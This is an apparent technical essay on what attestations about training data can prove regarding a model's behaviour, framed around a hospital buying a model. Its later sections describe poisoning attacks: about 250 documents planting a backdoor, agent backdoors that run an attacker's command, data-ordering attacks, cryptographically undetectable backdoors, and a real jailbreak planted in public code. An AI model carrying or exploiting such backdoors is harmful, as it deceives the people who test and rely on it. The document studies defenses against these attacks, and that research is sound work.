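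One way to defend the bridging premise is to make S more specific. At the extreme, S is "identical to D" and the premise also fixes w and r, so it covers a single run and is true whenever the finished model has B. But we can only find out whether the model has B by examining it, so the attestation adds nothing. A less specific S lets us use evidence from other training runs, but it also gives the premise more ways to be false.

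Mathematicians have proved bridging premises for a few specially designed procedures, such as certified defenses against poisoning and differentially private training. For ordinary training, the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Same data, different models

Two training runs on the same data that produce different behavior are enough to refute the claim about every run. Clear examples of this predate today's language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the early language model BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs to judge whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

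On new pairs of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tried pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model can do well on ordinary pairs with a shortcut, answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The training data did not determine whether a model would learn the shortcut or the grammar, so chance differences between runs did. However, the models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in the harder test.

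*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the problem. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. A good score on that held-out data supports a guarantee only about average performance on similar data.

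In one case, they trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the random initial weights at the fine-tuning stage. For the camera types in the training data, two of these models were almost identically calibrated, meaning that their predicted risks matched the true frequency of disease about equally well. For a camera type that was not in the training data, their calibration differed markedly. If the hospital's eye clinic used one of these two models, the difference could appear only after the clinic bought a new type of camera.

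In another of their experiments, 100 BERT models had similar accuracy at judging how alike two sentences are. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Newer and larger language models have fairly stable average scores across seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of programming scores across three seeds was at most about 0.5 percentage points for 32-billion-parameter models and was between 0.7 and 1.0 for 7-billion-parameter models. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found highly consistent training dynamics, apart from some outlier runs. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter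 models, even when every run saw the data in the same order.

Part of any such spread is noise from testing on a finite number of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated spread in true accuracy was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so a larger model doesn't necessarily vary less between runs.

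A stable average can also hide variation in individual results. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.0 to 54.5 on a set of benchmarks. But the effect of the training method being studied on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so the method appeared to hurt with one seed and help with another.

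The most informative experiment on this question concerns refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds for each. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models of a billion parameters each. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get around refusals, and correlated these failure rates between pairs of models.

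| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, but separate runs (one dataset only) | 0.844 |
| The same data, different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

All the models have a lot in common, whatever data they were trained on. But two runs on the same data are barely more similar in which prompts they fail on than two runs on different data. Even repeating a run with its original seed produced a noticeably different model, because small rounding differences between GPU computations grow during training. So the r in A(D, w, r) has to include the rounding as well as the seed for the first line of the argument to be strictly true.

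The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for 49% of the variation in failure rates, though with wide uncertainty (12% to 70%). The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%. Someone comparing two datasets using one model from each would rank them in the wrong order 23% of the time. An attestation of the data therefore provides some evidence about a model's overall failure rate, but very little about its particular weak points.

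Traits closer to values also vary across seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three seeds and then tested for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, though the pattern was stable when averaged over seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data causes broad harmful behavior, appeared consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

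Frontier models might be more uniform than this. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions grow more alike again late in training, while those of the smallest never do. But rare words converged less reliably than common ones, which is a concern for a hospital that cares about drug names. Testing this directly takes a lot of compute, since Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

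### Do the weights make the data irrelevant?

A skeptic could object that knowing the training data adds nothing for a verifier who already holds the weights. A model's behavior depends on its weights and its input, so two models with identical weights behave identically, however they were trained.

The skeptic is right that the weights determine behavior, but a verifier who has the weights still doesn't know how the model will respond to every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. Hospital pharmacists face the same problem with sealed vials. A vial's contents determine whether it is sterile, but opening every vial to check would leave none to use, so pharmacists rely on the manufacturer's batch record. The objection also assumes that the verifier has the weights, and a hospital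 that uses the model over the internet does not.

Still, the objection does show that data counts as evidence only when it changes the odds that remain after testing. Suppose the hospital, after its tests, puts the chance of a hidden backdoor at 1%, then learns that every record came from a vetted source. If 90% of clean models and only 10% of backdoored ones have data like that, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If backdoored models have such data as often as clean ones do, because poisoned records look like ordinary ones, the chance stays at 1%. The attestation is true in both cases, but its value as evidence depends on how the data relates to the behavior, so using it as evidence still requires a weaker form of the bridging premise.

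### A probabilistic bridging premise

The weaker premise is that running A on data with property S produces behavior B with probability at least 1 − δ. From this, we can conclude only that, before any testing, this model has B with probability at least 1 − δ.

Estimating δ takes many runs. If n independent runs all show a yes-or-no behavior, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that δ is below about 3/n. Showing that δ is below 1% takes about 300 runs, which is realistic for a small fine-tuning job but completely impractical for pretraining. After three successful runs, the number in several of the studies above, δ could still be 60%. Numerical scores are more informative than yes-or-no results. When three seeds give programming scores within a point or so of 62%, a fourth seed is unlikely to give 40%.

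The premise also assumes that the seed was chosen at random. If 5% of seeds give a bad model, a trainer who wants a bad model and tries 20 seeds has a 64% chance of finding one, and can then deliver it with an accurate attestation. To prevent this, the parties could draw the seed publicly, for instance from a lottery result, after the trainer has committed to the data and the procedure.

With those conditions met, the probabilistic premise is good enough when the concern is accidental failure. A hospital that wants a minimum average accuracy, and would notice a shortfall in use, can reasonably rely on a record of similar runs. The premise is not enough against a poisoner, who deliberately looks for datasets that have property S and still produce a bad model, because the success rate of innocent runs doesn't measure how hard those datasets are to find.

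The counterfactual guarantee must also allow for chance, because retraining would give a somewhat different model with or without one patient's record. The patient can only ask that the distribution of models that training might produce be nearly the same in both cases. Differential privacy defines this requirement precisely.

### Proving average behavior directly

The hospital can check some properties by testing the model, without examining its training data. Average accuracy is the easiest to check this way, and an attestation adds very little to the test. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), checking the model's output on about 4,600 randomly chosen notes measures its error rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size or training data.

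A harder question is whether the vendor's model is nearly as good as it could have been. Goldwasser and colleagues studied this for yes-or-no classifiers. Write L(h) for the error rate of a classifier h on the population, and L(H) for the lowest error rate that any classifier in a class H can reach. The prover, who trained h, wants to convince the verifier that L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. The verifier can estimate L(h) by sampling, but not L(H), which depends on how difficult the task is. If L(h) is 15%, the verifier can't tell from that number alone whether h is close to the best classifier in H.

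In *PAC verification*, a prover and a verifier exchange messages, and the verifier then accepts or rejects. If the prover is honest, the verifier accepts a good classifier with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover is dishonest, the probability that the verifier accepts a classifier that misses the target is at most δ, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

Suppose a prover wants to show that no better classifier exists among rules of the form "flag the patient if the blood marker is above t". The prover points out that 10% of all patients are ill with a marker below 5, and another 10% are healthy with a marker above 7. Any t low enough to flag one of those ill patients also flags all of those healthy ones, so every rule of this form is wrong for at least 10% of patients. The verifier needs only a small sample to check the sizes of the two groups. If the vendor's rule has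 an error rate of 11%, it is within one percentage point of the best rule of this form.

For rules that combine d such thresholds, the verifier needs roughly √d samples, while learning needs about d, but the guarantee weakens to an error rate of at most twice the lowest error rate, plus ε. For another class of functions, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that verification requires about as many samples as learning. These results cover simple mathematical classes, which are very different from language models.

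The method in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) drops the comparison with the best possible model and applies to any model that an auditor can query. It verifies rates, such as accuracy, the share of harmful outputs, or the difference in error between two groups of patients. In the simplest version, the auditor picks test cases at random, the vendor grades all of the model's answers, and the auditor regrades a few. If the vendor has overstated the pass rate by a share g, roughly that share of the grades must be false. For g = 1%, the vendor grades on the order of 10,000 answers, and an auditor who regrades 300 has about a 95% chance of finding a false grade.

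Couteau and colleagues show that the auditor must still collect about 1/g² fresh cases when these come from real patients, so the protocol reduces grading but not data collection. If the vendor's doctors and the auditor's doctors honestly disagree on 3% of notes, the protocol only works for gaps above 6%. The vendor must also freeze the model before the audit, because the guarantee would not cover a model changed afterwards.

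All of these guarantees are about averages on one stated distribution. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, point out that a guarantee about an average does not cover a user's particular input. They propose training models to prove to a checking algorithm that each answer is correct, which suits tasks where correctness has a mathematical definition.

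### Proving worst-case behavior

A guarantee for every input requires a different kind of proof. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise. Once a verifier knows which units are on, the network is a linear function and easy to analyze. But 50 units have about 10¹⁵ on-off patterns, and each extra unit doubles the number. Some methods rule out most patterns without checking each one, but no known method always does.

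The problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for solving it would also efficiently solve many other problems for which no efficient method is known. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved this even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Restricting the check to a small region of inputs doesn't remove the difficulty, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024).

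Transformers, the networks behind language models, appear harder to verify. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a certain output. No algorithm can solve this in every case for the idealized encoders that theorists usually study. An algorithm does exist for encoders that use fixed-precision numbers, as real computers do, but in some settings the problem is known to be harder than NP-hardness alone implies.

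Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, found that part of the difficulty arises in a single attention head, the component that sets how much each token draws on the others. Bounding a head's worst-case output is NP-hard even with only two tokens if the query token, the one drawing on the others, can vary. If that token is fixed, or if the verifier lists the allowed word substitutions in advance, an efficient exact method exists. Across all heads of GPT-2 small, Ataei's approximate bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of standard tools. A language model combines many heads with other components, so a bound on one head is still far from a bound on the model.

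Hardness results concern worst-case networks, and practical tools succeed on many ordinary ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 such tools. In a typical problem, the tool must determine whether any slight alteration to one picture would change the label a small image classifier gives it. The organizers still call neural network verification "an open problem".

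Faster tools would not be enough for the hospital, because verification also requires a mathematical definition of the forbidden behavior. "The label stays the same" can be checked by comparing outputs, but nobody has a formula for "this advice would harm the patient", so the hospital could not yet state the theorem it wants proved.

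## Backdoors that enter through the data

Of the hospital's four questions, the one about backdoors seems the most likely to have its answer in the training data. Testing rarely finds a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to type it. But many backdoors come from poisoning, in which someone places data in the training set to change how the trained model will behave. Poisoning can also make a model worse in general or shift the opinions it expresses on every input, but a poisoner who wants to stay hidden has good reason to prefer a backdoor. If the hospital could establish that nobody had poisoned D, it would rule out backdoors created this way.

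Such attacks have already happened outside laboratories. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and in 2025 the planted text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails.

### Two meanings of "clean"

A vendor who calls a dataset clean could mean that nobody has changed it since it was signed, or that it contains nothing harmful. An integrity claim covers only the first meaning.

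Suppose the vendor's scraper collects D in March, the vendor signs D's hash in April, and training starts in June. If an intruder alters a record in May, the hash no longer matches, and the vendor finds out before training. But if an attacker put a poisoned document on a public website in February, the scraper collected it and the vendor signed the hash of a dataset that already included it. The hash still matches in June, and every later check confirms that the document is still in D. If an engineer found the document and deleted it, the hash would no longer match and the attestation would fail.

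C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* blurs this distinction. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains a standard for signed records of where a file came from. Its guidance says a verifier can use a dataset's hash to check that the dataset "has not been modified by a poisoning attack". This is correct for the intruder in May, but the same section defines poisoning as either modifying existing data or adding malicious data, and on the open web a poisoner can add data long before there is a file to sign. The guidance also describes a model trained on protected data and software as ready to make "secure predictions", a conclusion that a signature can't support.

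C2PA is right that someone can also poison a model more subtly, by tampering with the order in which the trainer presents the data. A hash that ignores order would not detect this. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the order from a seed that depends on the committed data, which removes most of the freedom to choose the order.

### How little poison is enough

Earlier research measured poisoned data as a share of the training data, for example 0.1%. By that measure, large models look fairly safe, because an attacker targeting a model trained on 260 billion tokens would need to poison 260 million of them, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

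Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that this measure can be badly misleading. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight setups, and ran every combination with three seeds, for 72 models in all. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

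The backdoor's effect was measured by the increase in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. Output was already noticeably garbled at an increase of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the backdoor did not take hold with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

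The amount of clean text made little difference to the poison's effect, even among models of the same size, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so gives the model little evidence against the behavior the poison teaches. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution from the extra clean text they see, but that can't explain the result among models of the same size.

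This weakens distributional claims. A vendor could truthfully attest that 99.999% of the tokens in D came from vetted sources, and the remaining 0.001% could still contain six times the poison needed to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model. For simple backdoors, the hospital should consider the number of unvetted documents rather than their share.

Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a model with a trillion parameters, and gibberish is easy to teach. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple, with "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model that made it switch from English to German. When they continued training on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poisoned data. They did not test whether pretraining backdoors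 survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

*SilentCall*, a 2026 follow-up, supports part of the result and qualifies the rest. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that triggers hidden tool calls (requests to outside software). The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data had no consistent relationship with whether the backdoor took hold.

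A complicated behavior can require many more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, it failed at every model size. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 11% with another.

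Success rose with model size, from 13% to 52% to 93% for the more effective trigger. It also varied widely with the seed, and the 52% figure is the average of three runs that ranged from 24% to 84%. In two single runs with the less effective trigger, 50,000 documents gave 21% success in a model trained on 40 billion tokens but under 1% in a larger model trained on 100 billion. The poisoned share of the training data may matter for this behavior, or the difference may be chance. Either way, the figure of 250 documents applies to simple backdoors and is not a general threshold.

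Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors. The poisoned models had average benchmark scores within one point of the clean models' scores and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

### Does later clean training help?

A vendor might admit that its pretraining data came from the open web but point out that it carefully controlled all the later stages. There is contradictory evidence on whether this is enough.

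*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that about 90 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 24,500 were enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Later preference training (training on pairs of better and worse answers) with clean data switched this kind of backdoor off. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, however, the same kind of training had almost no effect. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92% after fine-tuning, 91% after preference training and 93% after reinforcement learning.

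*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that models that almost never showed the planted behavior after fine-tuning showed it more often after reinforcement learning on clean data.

The effect of model size is also unclear. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poison that shifts a model's preference between two named entities without a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. By contrast, larger models were more vulnerable to the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. The two studies used different behaviors and different later training, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

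Mixing clean data with poisoned data does not reliably weaken the poison's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model adopted a planted persona most often when an intermediate share of the data was poisoned. Some clean data strengthened the effect, while general instruction data almost eliminated it.

So a completeness claim that covers only the later stages does not rule out backdoors. The hospital also needs to know about the pretraining data, which nobody can read in full.

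### Searching the dataset

An auditor with access to D could read a random sample. Take a corpus of 260 million documents, which is about what 260 billion tokens would fill at 1,000 tokens each, and assume that 250 of the documents are poisoned. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − n/260,000,000)²⁵⁰

For n = 10,000, the chance that the sample includes a poisoned document is about 1%. To raise it to 95%, the auditor has to read about 3.1 million documents. At one minute each, that is nearly 30 years of full-time work, and the reading helps only if the auditor recognizes a poisoned document on sight.

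By the same formula, an auditor who finds no bad documents in a sample of 10,000 can conclude with 95% confidence only that D contains fewer than about 78,000 of them.

Software can scan every document, but it also has to detect poison accurately. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens, and assume that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough to create a backdoor. A filter that catches 99.9% of the poison lets through one poisoned document in a thousand, so the poisoner has to plant a thousand times as many. Banerjee and Aarne estimate this at 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus. If the filter catches 99%, the poisoner needs 29 million tokens.

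Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens per document, higher than the assumed 1,150. With their figure, the poisoner needs 420 million tokens against the better filter and 42 million against the worse one, both still tiny shares of the corpus.

The result is more encouraging when measured in documents, because the better filter raises the number an attacker needs from 250 to 250,000, whatever their length. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks. Getting 250,000 into a training corpus would take much more work, although a government could probably do it.

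The estimate is too favorable to the filter for two reasons. It leaves out false alarms, and a filter that discarded 1% of harmless text would throw away a trillion tokens. It also assumes the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document, although researchers have made poisoned data that passes filters even when the defender knows how the attack works. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers cannot guarantee clean data and should instead check an agent's commands before they run.

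### Models that vote

Another option is to train in a way that tolerates some bad records, so that a rough upper limit on their number would be enough. Researchers call such methods certified defenses because each of the model's answers comes with a proof of how much poisoned data it can withstand.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one for classifiers, which pick an answer from a fixed list. It works in three steps:

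1. Compute a number from each record and use it to assign the record to one of k groups. The assignment depends on that record alone, so adding or removing other records never moves it.
2. Train k separate models, one on each group.
3. Give every new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting one record changes one group, and therefore at most one model and one vote. This limit holds however harmful the record is, even if it completely corrupts that model.

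Imagine 250 models deciding whether a scan shows a tumor, with 180 voting yes and 70 voting no. The worst thing a changed record can do is turn a yes into a no, which narrows the gap of 110 by two. After 55 such changes the vote is tied at 125 each. The general formula is

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and t is 1 if the rule for breaking ties favors the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The answer here survives any 55 insertions or deletions, or 54 if ties go to "no". Replacing a record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the answer survives about 27 replacements.

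### From the attestation to a guarantee

This theorem supplies the bridging premise that ordinary training lacks. It also applies when the dataset D is already poisoned. If D contains at most b bad records, removing them takes at most b deletions, so whenever ρ is at least b, the models give the same answer they would have given if trained without those records. The verifier doesn't need to know which records are bad or what they were meant to do.

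The argument uses the attestation at every step. A proof of training shows that the vendor split the data and trained the models separately. A completeness claim shows that no records came from outside D. Without it, a limit on the bad records in D would be useless. If the proof only samples the run, as Training Witnesses does, b must also cover any undeclared records that could escape the checks. Each model must depend only on its own group, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the seeds. Strictly, the rounding must be repeatable too.

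The hospital still needs a value for b. An attestation alone does not provide one, but sampling or an origin claim could. If 500 clinicians each wrote 100 signed records and the hospital is confident that no more than two of the clinicians are malicious, then b is 200. The vendor could do better by grouping the records by author, because a malicious clinician would then control one vote no matter how many records they wrote.

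The hospital gets a counterfactual guarantee for one scan at a time. The scan with a vote of 180 to 70 has a strong certificate, while the next might split 130 to 120 and have almost none. A certificate shows only that the poison didn't change the answer, which could still be wrong.

The guarantee can also cover backdoors, because the same theorem applies to inputs that contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes this point, assuming that the trigger would have no effect on models trained without poison. However, certificates for ordinary test cases don't cover inputs that contain a trigger, so the hospital would have to compute a certificate for every live request and send those with close votes to a person.

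### The price in accuracy

With k models voting, no certificate can exceed k/2, so strong certificates need many models. But splitting the data among more models leaves each with fewer examples. The results of Levine and Feizi show how much this matters:

| Training data | Models voting | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
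| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

A model can learn to recognize digits from 20 examples. Recognizing photographs is harder, and beyond some point adding more models makes both the accuracy and the certificates worse.

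The method works better if the verifier can trust part of the data. In a second version, the photographs are trustworthy and only their labels might be wrong. Every model can learn general visual features from all the photographs and take only the labels from its own group. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89% accurate, and the predictions for at least half the test images withstood 392 false labels. A hospital whose scanners sign their images but whose labels come from outside contractors is in a similar position, so attesting the images alone would help it a lot.

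*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes one of several better voting schemes, in which each record contributes to several models in a structured way, but there may be little left to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, then no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a dataset of N. If so, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

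### How far voting reaches for language models

A language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, and each choice affects all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to this setting in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They certify two properties, stability and validity. Stability means that a limited amount of poisoned data cannot change any token in a stretch of output. Validity means that it cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, though it may change the wording. Validity is usually closer to what a user wants, because most changes of wording are harmless.

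In an experiment on tool calls, researchers divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 groups of 100 and trained a small adapter for a billion-parameter model on each group. For the median test case, a poisoner would have to change at least 249 examples to make the models choose a different tool call.

A certificate of this size makes sampling practical. If 249 or more of the 50,000 examples were bad, a random sample of 600 would contain at least one of them 95% of the time. An auditor who can recognize a bad example could read 600 in a couple of days and, if none were bad, conclude with 95% confidence that the poison had not changed the answer in the median case. By comparison, an auditor would need 3.1 million documents to find simple poison in a pretraining corpus.

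However, the vote is often wrong and slow to compute. It chose the correct tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model without fine-tuning, so a third of the calls were wrong for reasons that may be unrelated to poisoning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computation. Adapting only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

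Certificates for free text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also divided a preference dataset into 20 groups and trained models of one to four billion parameters. Simple voting guaranteed only about the first six tokens of a reply with one changed record, and less than one token on average with nine. The validity certificates did better, blocking a specified unsafe reply for its first 20 to 25 tokens with one changed record and its first eight or nine tokens with nine changed records. A clinical note runs to hundreds of tokens, so these guarantees would cover only its beginning.

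In practice, voting helps even when it can't guarantee protection. When Ghitu and Wicker tampered with 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covers, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and no more than 6% of the time against the vote.

All of this concerns fine-tuning. Applying the method to pretraining would mean splitting the corpus and training hundreds of models from scratch, each on less than one percent of the text. A model needs an enormous number of examples to learn to write fluent, knowledgeable prose, so N/n is small and, if the conjecture holds, no other method would help much.

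The guarantee has a gap for any vendor that fine-tunes someone else's model, because all 500 adapters share the same pretrained weights. If those weights already contain a backdoor, the trigger could make all 500 models give the same wrong answer, and the unanimous vote would produce the strongest possible certificate.

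## Backdoors that the data does not contain

Suppose experts have read all of D without finding a harmful record, and the vendor has proved that it used no other data. The model could still have a backdoor, because attesting D fixes only D in the formula A(D, w, r). The vendor, or an intruder in its systems, can still tamper with the training procedure A, the starting weights w or the random choices r, and can change the weights after training ends.

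### The order of the data

Training software normally picks each batch at random. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) had an attacker pick the batches instead. The attacker chose genuine images, with their real labels, whose average gradient was close to the one that poisoned images would have produced. The weights then moved almost as if the model had trained on poisoned images. Data forging also relies on the fact that different batches can produce nearly the same gradient.

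The target was an image classifier with ten categories, trained in batches of 32, so chance is 10%. With a trigger pattern that covered the whole image, an attacker who could see the model's weights got it to give the chosen label to 91% of triggered images. An attacker without access to the weights reached 56%. Putting the trigger directly into the training images gave over 99%. A trigger made of white lines reached only 34% with access to the weights and 18% without. Larger batches also weakened the backdoor when the attacker could see the weights, from 91% to 69% at a batch size of 128. Language models train on far larger batches, so the result may not carry over to them, though Shumailov and colleagues argue that a larger dataset gives the attacker more to choose from.

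The attacker in this attack could repeat some records and leave out others, as well as reorder them. When every record had to be used exactly once per pass, a harmful order still reduced the classifier's accuracy, sometimes to the level of guessing, but the backdoor experiments did not work. A completeness claim would be true in both cases, since every record came from D. Checking that each record appears exactly once per pass would rule out the backdoor as demonstrated. Fixing the order with a seed that the trainer could not choose would prevent the attacker from arranging the records at all.

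### Random numbers that hide a key

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that tampering with other random choices can hide a backdoor from every practical inspection. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to change a few unimportant details in any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

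The definition of "undetectable" compares honest training with a malicious procedure that outputs both a model and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given model much better than by guessing. How strong this is depends on what the inspector has:

- With query access, the inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs, like a hospital that uses a model over the internet.
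- With full access, the inspector also has the architecture, every weight and the training data.

When a tester can only query the model, the theorem covers any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on them. The malicious trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest, and takes over the output if the signature is valid. Without the private key, a tester will practically never set off the backdoor. Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a working trigger either. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the checking logic is explicit in the weights, so reading them can reveal that the component exists.

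Hiding a backdoor from someone with full access is harder. The main theorem concerns a simple kind of network called random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the loan application, written as a list of numbers. The trainer draws every gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them, so each cosine is a fixed random feature of the application. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The model approves the application if the total is positive and refuses it if the total is negative.

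The malicious trainer uses the agreed data and the agreed algorithm, but draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an application shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign. Suppose the weighted features of an application are −0.9, 0.4 and −0.2. The total is −0.7, so the bank refuses the loan. With the key added, the features become 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, the total is 0.7, and the bank approves the loan. This works for any output weights that the honest training found.

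Telling these random numbers from ordinary ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a random graph.

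The bank could therefore receive a valid proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data and still have a backdoored model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. These remedies suit a client who has chosen a standard algorithm and is only buying computing power. The hospital's vendor also designs the training procedure, so it has more places to hide a backdoor.

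### How far the theorems reach

The full-access theorems cover networks with one hidden layer whose features stay random. Ordinary deep learning adjusts all the weights, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive such training. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can also recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

More seriously, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later reported that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations of the Fourier model than the key allows. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over outsiders.

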